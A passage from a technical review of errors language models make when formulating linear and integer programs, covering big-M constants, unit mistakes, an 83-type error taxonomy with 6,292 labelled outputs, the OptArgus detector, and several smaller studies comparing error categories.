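| 5 | (4, 4) | 220 | 243 |
| 20 | (4, 4) | 220 | 280.1 |
| 1,000,000 | (4, 4) | 220, or almost 280 if the solver accepts a tiny z | 292.5 |

The smallest valid constant, 5, leaves a gap of 23 between the bound and the true optimum, and 1,000,000 leaves a gap more than three times as large. The larger gap makes no practical difference in a problem with 29 feasible plans, but it can in a large one. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026), which uses big-M constraints in a product-selection problem, notes that solving times are often highly sensitive to the big-M constants and derives smaller ones that leave the problem unchanged.

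The problem's data often contain a good value for M. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) prompts language models to write a separate constraint for each customer, with that customer's demand as M, instead of limiting a facility's total shipments with a constant of 1,000. Suppose a warehouse serves two customers who need 4 and 6 units. With the single constant, a fractional solution can serve both by opening 1% of the warehouse at 1% of its cost. With separate constraints, the whole warehouse has to be open to meet either customer's demand in full.

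### Indicator constraints

Some solvers accept the rule itself, "if z = 0, then y = 0", as an indicator constraint, which needs no M from the modeller. Gurobi suggests indicator constraints when the modeller can't find a tight bound, because they may give more accurate solutions, but warns that models with them often take longer to solve.

Indicator constraints remove the need to choose a big-M value, but a language model can still leave the constraint out or write "if z = 1, then y = 0". These errors have the same results as the omitted and reversed links above.

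### The numerical errors compared

Pairs in brackets are numbers of tables and chairs.

| Error | Relation to the true model | Signal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour limit in minutes, coefficients in hours | Relaxation | None from the solver; adding up the hours exposes it | (2, 7), reported profit 280, needs 32 of 25 hours |
| Labour coefficients in minutes, limit in hours | Restriction | Infeasible | No plan |
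| Only the chair's labour in minutes | Restriction | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
| Set-up cost in cents | Same plans, wrong objective | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
| Protein contents as 10 and 40, requirement as 0.2 | Relaxation | None from the solver; testing the feed exposes it | Feed has 10% protein instead of 20% |
| Cost table transposed (three depots) | Same plans, wrong objective | None; the optimal value is right | Costs 150 instead of 30 |
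| Prices one week off (paint shop) | Same plans, wrong objective | None | Costs 75 instead of 55 |
| Shift coverage undercounted (police) | Restriction | None | Costs $3,744 instead of $3,132 |
| M = 2 | Restriction | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
| Set-up link omitted | Relaxation | Chairs without the line, if the output shows z | Right quantities now, reported profit 280; wrong plan at a set-up cost of 100 |
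| Set-up link reversed | Neither | Chairs without the line, if the output shows z | Same as when the link is omitted |
| M = 1,000,000 | Equivalent in exact arithmetic | A tiny non-zero z, if the output shows it | May report almost 280; may be slow on large problems |

### How often language models make these errors

More studies describe these errors than count them. Li and colleagues defined separate labels for wrong units, reversed big-M constraints and badly chosen constants, but they sorted real outputs only into broad families. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* has repair rules for wrong parameter values, mismatched units and faulty activation logic, but its overall error profile combines 24 categories into eight groups. In *AlphaOPT*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a library of modelling lessons from failed attempts. The library has entries for inconsistent units and the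 size of M, which suggests that both problems arise in practice but does not show how often.

The workforce-scheduling study reports error counts, but from a very small sample. Experts reviewed GPT-4o's formulations of 20 staffing problems and found 18 errors in 13 of them. Eight were wrong coefficients in the staffing requirements, usually because GPT-4o had misidentified when a shift or lunch break began or how long it lasted. Two involved shifts that ran past the end of the schedule, one was a wrong objective coefficient and one was a wrong linking constraint. The single linking error is weak evidence about big-M constraints in general, because many staffing problems, including the police example, have no yes/no variables to link. The high share of coefficient errors may also be specific to shift scheduling, where the modeller has to work out the coefficients from start times and durations.

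*An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* also tested a system in which GPT-4o only extracted the data and fixed rules assembled the program. The system got 18 of the 20 problems right. In one of the two it failed, employees earned a $25 bonus for each weekend day, and GPT-4o got the shift costs wrong in all five attempts. Even after the researchers listed every shift's working days and rest days in the prompt, GPT-4o gave a five-day shift starting on Saturday a bonus of $25 instead of $50. The tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer language models may count weekend days more reliably.

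## A taxonomy of 83 error types and 6,292 labelled models

Many of the examples in the preceding sections come from Li and colleagues, who also counted the errors that language models make. In May 2026 they published a classification of 83 error types, expert labels for 6,292 outputs from 13 language models, and OptArgus, a system that searches for errors automatically. Each output consists of a symbolic model and the solver code that goes with it.

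### Comparing the text, the symbolic model and the code

The study compares three objects: the problem description P, the symbolic model M and the solver code S. Let R_sym(P, M) be 1 if the symbolic model represents the described problem faithfully and 0 if it does not. Let R_imp(M, S) be 1 if the code implements the symbolic model faithfully and 0 if it does not. An output is correct only when

R_sym(P, M) = 1 and R_imp(M, S) = 1.

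Li and colleagues call a failure of either condition a hallucination. Equivalent formulations count as correct, such as code that sets a limit as a variable's bound instead of as a separate constraint.

An output can fail this test even when the solver receives the right program. Suppose the symbolic model for the workshop minimises profit by mistake, but the code maximises it. The solver returns the right plan even though the symbolic model doesn't match the description and the code doesn't match the symbolic model. A firm that only runs the code would be unaffected, but one that checks the symbolic model and trusts the code to match it would be checking a different program from the one the solver receives.

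The classification has four families, which divide into 24 groups and then into the 83 types.

| Family | Groups | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 5 | 18 | Reversed sense, omitted cost, average used in place of the worst case |
| Variable | 5 | 18 | Missing time index, fractions allowed for whole units, wrong sign |
| Constraint | 9 | 31 | Missing stock balance, misread quantifier, reversed big-M constraint |
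| Implementation | 5 | 16 | Constraint missing from the code only, incomplete loop, wrong variable printed |

Some of the 83 types do not make the mathematics wrong. Three implementation types concern what the code does after the solver finishes, such as printing a result left over from an earlier run. Three variable types concern inefficient design. For example, if a factory has two identical machines, swapping their names turns any schedule into an equivalent one, and the solver may waste time examining both. A symbolic model that does not prevent this counts as an error, even though its best plan is right.

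### Where one type ends and another begins

The taxonomy groups errors into families by where they arise, not by their effect. In the workshop example, four mistakes, each from a different family, lead to the same plan for four tables and four chairs, with a reported profit of 280 instead of 220.

| Mistake | Family | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits the set-up cost | Objective | Omission of a key objective term |
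| The symbolic model has no link between chairs and the chair line | Variable | Missing coupling between master and auxiliary variables |
| The symbolic model has the link reversed, as y ≤ 20(1 − z) | Constraint | Big-M direction error |
| The symbolic model has the right link, but the code leaves it out | Implementation | Omitted constraint materialization |

Li and colleagues class a missing link between two variables as a variable error, even though the program lacks a constraint, because they treat it as a failure to make the variables work together. They use their "missing constraint" group for the basic structure of a problem, such as stock balances, capacities and starting conditions. Moving missing links into that group would lower the count of variable errors and raise the count of constraint errors for the same outputs.

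Implementation errors are easier to distinguish from other errors. A mistake counts as an implementation error only if the code departs from the symbolic model, which prevents one mistake from counting twice. If the symbolic model omits the labour constraint and the code copies it faithfully, the output has a constraint error and no implementation error. If the symbolic model includes the constraint and the code drops it, the output has only an implementation error.

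Similar rules separate variable errors from constraint errors. In the earlier delivery example, replacing the two customers' separate demands with a total is a constraint error, because the program still has a variable for each customer. If the program had only one variable, for the total delivered, it could not represent how much each customer receives, and this would be a variable error.

Within the objective family, the classification distinguishes a missing term from one attached to the wrong quantity, which it calls a "coefficient misbinding". If the workshop program multiplies the 60 by the number of chairs instead of by z, it charges the set-up cost once per chair. The solver then returns seven tables and no chairs, whereas omitting the cost leaves the plan unchanged.

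Other boundaries between types depend on why the language model made the mistake, which may not be clear from the output. Suppose each customer needs exactly one service centre but the program requires at most one. This could be a misread quantifier, an equality replaced by an inequality in an attempt to simplify, or a constraint that is too weak. The classification has a separate type for each, and its examples for the last two both change "equal to one" to "at most one". All three types belong to the family of constraint errors, so the overlap affects only the choice of type within that family.

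### The problems, the language models and the labels

The 484 problems come from existing benchmarks. Of these, 229 come from the easy set of linear programs in MAMO, a collection of mathematical modelling problems, and 36 from its complex set. Another 140 come from ReSocratic, 69 from NL4Opt and 10 from IndustryOR. Six operations-research experts kept a problem only if its description had no material ambiguity, its reference answer was correct, and they could certify both a symbolic model and working code for it. They also checked that the code still behaved properly after small changes.

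This selection avoids the faulty reference answers found in many benchmarks. It also removes most cases where a language model must guess what a description means, so the labels measure errors on problems with a clear right answer. Real business requests are often less clear.

The problems were also fairly easy, with about three in five coming from NL4Opt or the easy MAMO set. *OPT-Engine* describes such benchmarks as textbook-sized and warns that language models have probably seen the problems during training. A language model that has memorized a solution will make fewer errors than it would on a new problem of the same difficulty.

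Nine of the 13 language models were general-purpose, such as DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and several versions of Qwen3. Developers had trained the other four specifically to write optimisation models. Li and colleagues left out stronger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, because they would have made too few errors on the 484 problems for a large labelling study. The overall error rate is therefore not an estimate for the best language models available in 2026.

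Li and colleagues say the stronger models would still make structural errors on harder problems, but experts would need far more time to label the outputs. *OptiVerse*, a benchmark of 1,000 problems, gives some support for the first claim. Even GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 struggled to exceed 27% accuracy on its hard problems, mainly because of errors in modelling logic. However, the benchmark includes game theory and optimal control, so that percentage cannot be applied to linear and integer programs.

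The experts compared each output's description, symbolic model and code with the certified versions. They recorded whether the output was correct and which of the four families of error it contained. They did not assign any of the 83 types, because neighbouring types are hard to tell apart and one output can contain several interacting errors. The study therefore shows how often the models made variable errors, but not how often they omitted integrality or an index.

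Li and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with one another. When they published the study, they had not released the code, data or labels, so other researchers could not yet check individual labels. They promised to release them once a journal or conference accepted the study.

### Which families were most common

The experts found at least one error in 2,084 of the 6,292 outputs (33.1%). Variable errors appeared in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. These counts add up to more than 2,084 because some outputs had errors in more than one family. An output with several errors in the same family counts once for that family.

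The table gives the percentage of outputs with each kind of error for six of the language models and for all 13 together. SIRL and ORLM are two of the specially trained models.

| Language model | Objective | Variable | Constraint | Implementation | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.4 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.8 | 39.3 | 3.9 | 12.2 | 46.5 |
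| Qwen3-4b | 2.7 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 82.0 | 86.6 |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 28.1 |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 7.2 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 2.3 | 49.6 |
| All 13 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 33.1 |

Implementation errors rank second only because Qwen3-4b, the smallest model in the study, produced 397 of the 675 outputs that contain them. The other 12 language models produced 278 outputs with implementation errors and 531 with constraint errors. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had no implementation errors.

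Most of Qwen3-4b's implementation errors were also easy to detect. Only 11 of its faulty outputs returned the reference value, so at least 386 of the 397 would have failed answer matching. Many may have crashed, since OptArgus is instructed to classify syntax errors and unfinished code as implementation errors. The count of 675 is therefore a poor measure of how often code silently departs from a symbolic model.

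The four specially trained language models produced 351 of the 571 outputs with constraint errors. They made such errors in 18.1% of their outputs, compared with 5.1% for the nine general-purpose models. The two groups' rates of variable errors were much closer, at 16.7% and 18.4% respectively. Size alone does not explain the difference in constraint errors, because the general-purpose Qwen3-8b is about as large as most of the specially trained models and made constraint errors in only 3.9% of its outputs. But the specially trained models build on older language models, so the study cannot show whether the training caused the difference.

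Most faulty outputs from the more accurate language models had variable errors. The four models with the lowest error rates, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and MiniMax-M2.5, produced 361 faulty outputs in total. Of these, 269 had a variable error, 83 a constraint error, 9 an implementation error and 5 an objective error.

Missing integrality probably causes many of the variable errors, although this cannot be confirmed from the labels. The instructions for OptArgus give more space to this mistake than to any other variable error, and it can be hard to judge. Under one rule, the phrase "how many" is strong evidence that a variable must take whole numbers, but under later rules it is not enough by itself. The answer to "How many acres should the farm plant with wheat?", for example, could be a fraction. If the experts had to settle similar questions, some of the 1,126 labels depend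 on how they read the text.

The count of objective errors may be low partly because textbook exercises usually state the goal outright, such as maximising profit or minimising cost, while a real request may leave the goal vague or include several. ORLM alone produced 35 of the 92 outputs with objective errors.

All 13 language models worked on the same 484 problems, so a single difficult problem could add as many as 13 outputs to a family's count. The 6,292 outputs therefore provide less independent evidence than outputs from 6,292 separate problems would, and another set of problems could change the ranking of the families. Li and colleagues do not show how the errors are distributed across problems.

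### Errors behind a matching answer

The labels also show how often answer matching misses errors. The 13 language models returned the reference value in 4,788 outputs, and the experts found errors in 580 of these (12.1%). Answer matching would therefore have accepted 27.8% of the 2,084 faulty outputs.

| Language model | Reference value returned | Fully correct | Matching outputs with an error |
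|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 388 (80.2%) | 384 (79.3%) | 4 (1.0%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 429 (88.6%) | 412 (85.1%) | 17 (4.0%) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 414 (85.5%) | 393 (81.2%) | 21 (5.1%) |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 437 (90.3%) | 348 (71.9%) | 89 (20.4%) |
| Qwen3-32b | 343 (70.9%) | 259 (53.5%) | 84 (24.5%) |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 354 (73.1%) | 244 (50.4%) | 110 (31.1%) |
| All 13 | 4,788 (76.1%) | 4,208 (66.9%) | 580 (12.1%) |

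The percentages in the last column are shares of the matching outputs. The other percentages are shares of all outputs from that language model.

Answer matching can produce a misleading ranking. SIRL returned the reference value more often than any other language model in the study, but it falls to seventh place when only fully correct outputs count. SIRL's developers trained it with feedback from a solver. If such feedback rewards right answers, it does not penalize errors that leave the answer unchanged. This might explain SIRL's drop, but the study did not test it, and ORLM and Qwen3-32b had even higher rates of hidden errors.

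The 12.1% depends heavily on which language models the study included. The rate was 19.7% for the four specially trained models, 8.5% for the nine general-purpose ones, and 4.0% for the four language models with the fewest errors overall. MiniMax-M2.5's rate of 1.0% rests on four outputs, and one of the study's tables marks that model's results as from an "old batch" without explanation.

The experts did not report the families of the hidden errors separately, but some minimums can be worked out from the totals. Of Qwen3-32b's 225 faulty outputs, 190 had a variable error and 35 did not. Even if all 35 were among its 84 hidden errors, the other 49 must have involved variables. By the same reasoning, at least 33 of ORLM's 110 hidden errors involved constraints. Those errors may have had no effect given the particular numbers in the problem.

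Every output that the experts judged fully correct returned the reference value, so answer matching rejected none of them wrongly. This is partly true by definition, because the classification counts a wrongly reported value, such as one with the wrong sign, as an implementation error.

The 580 hidden errors do not include every silent error. Another 1,504 faulty outputs did not return the reference value, and the study does not separate those that crashed or were infeasible from those that returned a plausible but wrong optimum. The 580 may also include outputs whose symbolic model was wrong but whose code gave the solver the right program.

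### Testing a detector with planted errors

Li and colleagues planted errors in the 484 certified models to test whether software could find and name them. Each test case contained exactly one error of a known type. They aimed for 30 cases per type, but only 35 types reached that number. Another 23 had between 1 and 29 cases, and the remaining 25 had none because the researchers could not introduce the error cleanly into any of the available problems.

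| Family | Types | Types with at least one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | 10 | 271 |
| Variable | 18 | 15 | 355 |
| Constraint | 31 | 18 | 257 |
| Implementation | 16 | 15 | 383 |
| Total | 83 | 58 | 1,266 |

The constraint family has the most types but the fewest cases, so the test is weakest where the classification is most detailed.

OptArgus checks the description, symbolic model and code without a reference model, so a firm could use it on a new problem. It has four specialist prompts, one for each family of errors. A language model acting as coordinator summarises the case and selects which prompts to run. Each specialist returns possible errors with quotations as evidence, and the coordinator can send a doubtful error to another specialist for review. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and side effects of other errors, and rank the rest. If nothing remains, OptArgus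 reports no error.

The researchers compared this system with a single prompt that contained the same classification and examined everything at once. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Certified models with no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors with the right family ranked first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors with the right group ranked first | 43.1% | 47.3% |
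| Planted errors with the exact type ranked first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Average number of errors reported per planted error | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| F1 score for finding faulty outputs among the 6,292 | 0.521 | 0.617 |

OptArgus improves on the single prompt most clearly in false alarms. The single prompt reported at least one error in more than half of the correct models, compared with about one in seven for OptArgus. Even that rate could be a nuisance in practice. If a firm used OptArgus on outputs like Kimi-K2.5's, of which about 15 in 100 are faulty, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would flag about 12 or 13 of the 85 correct outputs. Nearly half of its alarms would then be false, even if it caught every faulty output.

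For planted errors, OptArgus ranked the right family first in 76.7% of cases but the right group first in only 47.3%. When it had the right group, it usually had the exact type too. Groups within a family often differ by the supposed cause of a mistake, such as a misread rule or a faulty simplification, so some of these misses may be due more to overlapping definitions than to a failure to detect the error.

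The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of faulty outputs that the system flags, FP the number of correct outputs that it flags, and FN the number of faulty outputs that it misses. A perfect system scores 1. But a system that flagged all 6,292 outputs without reading them would find all 2,084 faulty ones, raise 4,208 false alarms and score 0.498. The single prompt's 0.521 is barely better than that, and OptArgus's 0.617 is a moderate improvement.

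The prompts may also fit these benchmarks too closely. Li and colleagues added a block of detailed guidance to each specialist prompt, with phrases such as "profit-per-bushel" and "at most 4 children" that look like details from individual exercises. When they removed these blocks, the share of planted errors with the exact type ranked first fell from 40.3% to 22.8%, below the single prompt's 33.9%. Li and colleagues do not say whether they wrote the guidance using problems outside the test set. If they used the test problems, the results overstate how well OptArgus would work on new ones.

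Changing the underlying language model also reduced OptArgus's advantage over the single prompt. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus reported no error in 72.7% of the certified models, compared with 60.3% for the single prompt. It ranked the exact type first for 36.9% of the planted errors, and the single prompt for 36.8%.

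## Smaller studies that sort failures by hand

Li and colleagues found variable errors in about twice as many outputs as constraint errors. Four smaller studies also sorted failures by the part of the program that was wrong. Two found that constraint errors were the most common, one found slightly more variable errors than constraint errors, and one found that the most common cause differed between language models. All four examined only answers that failed a test, whereas Li and colleagues' experts labelled every output, including those that returned the reference value.

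### Missing, spurious and incorrect parts

*ORThought* compares three ways of prompting a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, on 457 problems from four benchmarks. Its own method, also called ORThought, makes the model identify the objective, the variables and the constraints, in that order, before writing any mathematics. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step without a fixed plan, and in Reflexion it reviews feedback on a failed attempt and tries again.

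The study sorts errors by the part at fault (variables, objective, constraints, parameters or code) and by whether the element is missing, spurious (invented) or incorrect. In the objective, a missing or spurious element is a single term.

Under all three methods, constraints had the most errors, followed by variables and then objectives. Incorrect elements outnumbered missing and spurious ones in every part, so a reviewer who only checks that every rule in the text has a constraint would overlook the most common kind of error. The number of missing elements hardly differed between the methods, so the more structured prompt did little to help the language model find every requirement. It helped more with variables and objectives, where ORThought made the fewest errors and chain-of-thought prompting the most.

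These rankings describe failures on fairly hard problems. The published success rates imply that ORThought failed on about 118 of the 457 problems in an average run. About 50 of those failures came from LogiOR, a new benchmark of 92 logistics problems, and 35 from the study's corrected version of IndustryOR. NLP4LP, a set of 264 mostly simple problems, contributed only 29. About 10 of the 118 failures were on nonlinear problems. All three methods used the same language model on the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The study's description of the error analysis does not identify who applied the labels.

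One failed answer can add several errors to the count. In an example from the study, a firm processes raw material, and each unit yields both two units of a basic product and three of an advanced one. The language model instead treated the products as alternatives, with a separate variable for the material turned into each. The study records an incorrect variable, an incorrect constraint, because the program let output be at most the yield instead of equal to it, and an incorrect objective, because the revenue depended on the wrong variables.

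The variable error in this example causes the objective error. Counting both shows how much of the formulation needs repair, but it overstates how many separate mistakes the language model made. Constraints contain variables too, so a single badly chosen variable can increase the number of constraint errors.

ORThought also includes a repair step, which runs only when the code fails. In a separate test on 31 problems with such failures, the step got the code running for 25, but only 11 of these then gave the right optimum. Some of the other 14 may have ended with an infeasible status, but for the rest, the repair removed the only sign that the program was wrong.

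### Errors that remain after automatic correction

Zhou and colleagues examined the failures that remained after they applied SemOPT, their correction system. SemOPT uses GPT-4.1 Nano to write programs in three layers: a modelling strategy, a mathematical model and solver code. A second language model, trained to recognise programs that match their descriptions, scores the results. If the first attempt scores poorly, SemOPT searches for a better one and can go back to any of the three layers.

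The system still gave wrong answers to 40 problems from IndustryOR, ComplexOR and the complex set of MAMO, out of a total of 171 implied by the reported accuracies. Zhou and colleagues traced each error to the layer where it began and sorted the errors in the mathematical model by component.

| Where the error began | Errors |
|---|---|
| Modelling strategy | 9 |
| Mathematical model: constraints | 15 |
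| Mathematical model: variables | 7 |
| Mathematical model: objective | 4 |
| Mathematical model: parameters | 2 |
| Solver code | 3 |

Of the 28 errors in the mathematical model, 15 are in constraints and 7 are in variables. But some variable errors may be counted under strategy, because SemOPT defines the decision variables in the strategy layer, where it also makes choices such as whether to use a linear or a mixed-integer program. If all nine strategy errors concerned variables, there would be 16 variable errors and 15 constraint errors. The numbers are also small. Even if constraint and variable errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

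SemOPT had already removed many of GPT-4.1 Nano's errors, so the 40 errors are not a random sample of what the model gets wrong. Between 33% and 47% of the programs SemOPT tried during its search failed to run at first, depending on the benchmark, and it repaired most of them. Only three code errors remained because code is easy to repair, not because the model seldom gets it wrong.

The correction system may also have changed the balance between errors in variables and errors in constraints. Zhou and colleagues trained the scoring model partly on programs with planted errors, such as integer variables made continuous, reversed inequalities and deleted constraints. If it learned to recognise some of these better than others, the remaining errors will include a disproportionate share of the kinds it misses. In one test, they took a correct program with whole-number food quantities and changed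 only the problem text, to allow fractions. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.41, below the 0.6 at which SemOPT accepts a program without searching further. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the system can catch integrality mistakes before anyone counts them.

Most of the 40 errors were probably silent. SemOPT gives a score of zero to a program that still fails after repair, so it normally returns one that runs. The paper does not say who classified the errors.

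### One dominant error per answer

*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* tests MIND, a method that trains a language model on practice problems built from its common errors and uses a stronger model to correct its failed answers. The researchers randomly sampled 300 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B before this training and 300 after it. Three experts independently chose the dominant error in each answer from a list of 16 types. The paper describes their agreement as high but gives no figure, and it does not say which problems the answers came from.

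The table gives the share of answers with each dominant error. The totals for each part are sums of the published percentages.

| Dominant error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Variables, total** | **36.0%** | **41.3%** |
| Incorrect variables | 12.1% | 15.5% |
| Incorrect variable types | 11.8% | 7.1% |
| Unneeded variables | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Omitted variables | 4.4% | 10.6% |
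| **Constraints, total** | **30.6%** | **39.9%** |
| Incorrect constraint | 11.8% | 15.5% |
| Omitted constraint | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Equality and inequality confused | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Unneeded constraints | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Advanced technique missing or misused | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| **Objective, total** | **21.6%** | **12.4%** |
| Incorrect terms | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Omitted terms | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Advanced technique missing or misused | 2.7% | 5.3% |
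| Unneeded terms | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Reversed sense | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| **Parameters, total** | **11.8%** | **6.4%** |
| Missing or wrongly defined | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Correctly defined but misused | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Before training, the most common single error type is an incorrect objective term, but the objective ranks third when errors are totaled by part. The ranking of single types depends on how finely the list divides each part, so the totals are better for comparing with other studies.

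Variable errors are slightly more common than constraint errors both before and after training. The percentages cannot come from exactly 300 answers, since 12.1% of 300 is 36.3. Totals of 297 and 283 fit almost exactly, which suggests that a few answers received no label. With those totals, variable errors outnumber constraint errors by 107 to 91 before training and by 117 to 113 afterwards. If the two were equally common, random sampling would typically produce a gap of about 14 or 15, so neither difference is firm evidence that variables fail more often.

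The lead also depends on counting parameter errors separately. Some schemes would treat a wrong number in a resource limit as a constraint error. If all the parameter errors were of this kind and were counted that way, constraint errors would be ahead before training, at 42.4% to 36.0%.

The experts' labels agree with *ORThought* that incorrect elements are more common than missing ones. Before training, incorrect constraints and confused equalities together are the main error in 15.8% of the answers, omitted constraints in 10.1% and unneeded ones in 3.7%. The difference is larger for variables, where the wrong variable or the wrong type accounts for 23.9% and omission for 4.4%. Because the two studies used different language models and different coding rules, their agreement makes this result more credible than either study's ranking of the parts.

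Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 62.7% with training, so the shares after training describe fewer failures. If the sampled answers were typical of those benchmarks, variable errors were the main fault in about 19 answers per 100 problems before training and 15 afterwards, although their share of the failures rose. By the same estimate, wrong or missing advanced techniques in the constraints, such as indicator constraints, rose from 0.5 to 4.4 per 100 problems.

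The paper explains this pattern by saying that training removed simple errors and left the deeper ones. Part of the pattern could also arise because the experts label each answer with only its dominant error. Suppose an answer to the workshop problem gets the profit on a chair wrong and also lacks the link between chairs and the chair line. If the experts consider the wrong profit dominant, they don't count the missing link. Once training corrects the profit, the answer still fails, and the experts now count the missing link, even though the language model is no worse at writing links than before.

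Such overlaps are probably common. On average, about a third of the parts in Qwen2.5-7B's wrong formulations were faulty, and the share was still 29% for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. At these rates, a wrong formulation with more than a few parts would usually contain several errors.

### Recent models on large problems

*FrontierOR* tested 12 language models that are larger or more recent than the small models GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-7B, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 180 tasks drawn from operations-research papers. The large version of the median task has roughly 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. Each language model received a task description and a data format, and wrote a complete program that could call Gurobi, use its own search method or combine the two.

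A separate checker then tested whether the returned plan satisfied every hard constraint, which exposes violations that would otherwise be silent.

The study sorted the failures into five categories, including constraint specification, implementation, and violations of the required data format. Constraint errors were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1% of the labels) and for Grok-4.20, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and LLaMA-4-Maverick (between 34.8% and 45.7%). Implementation errors, such as undefined variables in the code, were the largest category for Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (32.0%).

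These percentages are shares of each language model's errors, so they don't measure how often it makes them. Claude Opus 4.6 returned a feasible plan in 58% of the large test runs and LLaMA-4-Maverick in 9%. Even if constraint errors made up the same share of both models' errors, they could be far more frequent in LLaMA-4-Maverick's programs.

It is also unclear whether people or a language model assigned the categories, because the main text leaves the labelling procedure to an appendix. Without that information, the figures deserve less weight than counts based on labels from known experts.

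The test is more likely to catch constraint errors that make a program too permissive than ones that make it too strict. A plan that breaks a hard rule always fails, but on the large problems the study accepts plans within 1% of Gurobi's result, so an invented rule that raises the cost by half a percent goes undetected. The main text also names no category specific to variables or objectives, so the study cannot show whether errors are more common in constraints than in those parts.

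### How the categories correspond

The table places nine mistakes in the workshop program under each classification, according to the published definitions. Where the definitions can be read two ways, it gives both readings.

| Mistake | Li and colleagues | *ORThought* | MIND | Zhou and colleagues | *FrontierOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of tables allowed | Variable | Incorrect variable | Incorrect variable type | Variable or strategy | None named |
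| No variable for the chair line | Variable | Missing variable | Omitted variable | Variable or strategy | None named |
| Labour constraint omitted | Constraint | Missing constraint | Omitted constraint | Constraint | Constraint specification |
| Invented rule, x ≥ 2y | Constraint | Spurious constraint | Unneeded constraint | Constraint | Constraint specification |
| Set-up link omitted | Variable | Missing constraint | Omitted constraint or advanced technique | Constraint | Constraint specification |
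| Set-up cost omitted | Objective | Missing objective term | Omitted objective term | Objective | None named |
| Labour per chair copied as 2 instead of 4 | Constraint | Parameter | Parameter | Parameter | Constraint specification or implementation |
| Labour constraint in the symbolic model but not in the code | Implementation | Code | Omitted constraint | Solver code | Constraint specification or implementation |
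| Call to a function that does not exist | Implementation | Code | None | Solver code | Implementation |

The schemes classify the plainest mistakes, such as an omitted labour limit, in the same way. They differ most on the set-up link, which only Li and colleagues treat as a variable error, and on wrong numbers, for which Li and colleagues have no separate category.

The same error can fit more than one category. Zhou and colleagues describe an IndustryOR problem whose text implies, but does not state, that a firm may deliver orders late. The first program required stock never to fall below zero, which rules out late delivery. They call the missed requirement an implicit constraint, but the corrected formulation also adds a variable for the backlog. Someone sorting failures by hand could reasonably record this one as a wrong constraint, a missing variable or a wrong lower bound.

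The error can also be silent. Suppose a firm has orders for 5 units in each of two weeks. A unit costs 3 to make in the first week and 1 in the second, and late delivery costs 1 per unit. The best plan is to make all 10 units in the second week, which costs 15. A program that forbids late delivery returns a workable plan that costs 20.

### Why the rankings differ

Li and colleagues may have got this result because their experts also labelled outputs that returned the reference value. Their study therefore counts errors that leave the optimal value unchanged, which studies of failed answers miss. If most of these errors involve variables, the variable count would be high only because the experts labelled a wider set of outputs.

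Li and colleagues' totals seem to allow for constraint errors to outnumber variable errors among failed answers. If all 580 faulty outputs that returned the reference value had a variable error, 1,126 − 580 = 546 outputs with variable errors would remain among the failed answers. The failed answers could also include all 571 outputs with constraint errors.

The figures for two of the language models rule that out. SIRL had 89 faulty outputs with a matching value but only 70 outputs with variable errors in total. For ORLM, the counts were 110 and 91. So at least 19 of each model's faulty outputs with a matching value had no variable error, which raises the minimum number of variable errors among failed answers from 546 to 584.

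The same reasoning lowers the maximum for constraints. Only 58 of SIRL's faulty outputs had no constraint error, so at least 31 of its 89 matching ones must have had one. For ORLM, the minimum is 33. Subtracting these 64 from the 571 outputs with constraint errors leaves at most 507 among the failed answers.

Variable errors thus still outnumber constraint errors when only failures are counted, though including outputs with matching answers may have widened the gap. Variable errors appear in at least 584 (39%) of the 1,504 failed outputs, and constraint errors in at most 507 (34%). The MIND experts' figures before training were similar, at 36.0% and 30.6%, although an output in Li and colleagues' study can count toward both groups.

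Different rules about integrality are a more promising explanation. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* notes that some benchmark texts do not make clear whether a quantity must be a whole number, so its accuracy tests accept an answer if either the whole-number or the fractional version gives the reference value. If the researchers used the same rule to choose which wrong answers their experts examined, that rule would have excluded many answers whose only error was the variable type.

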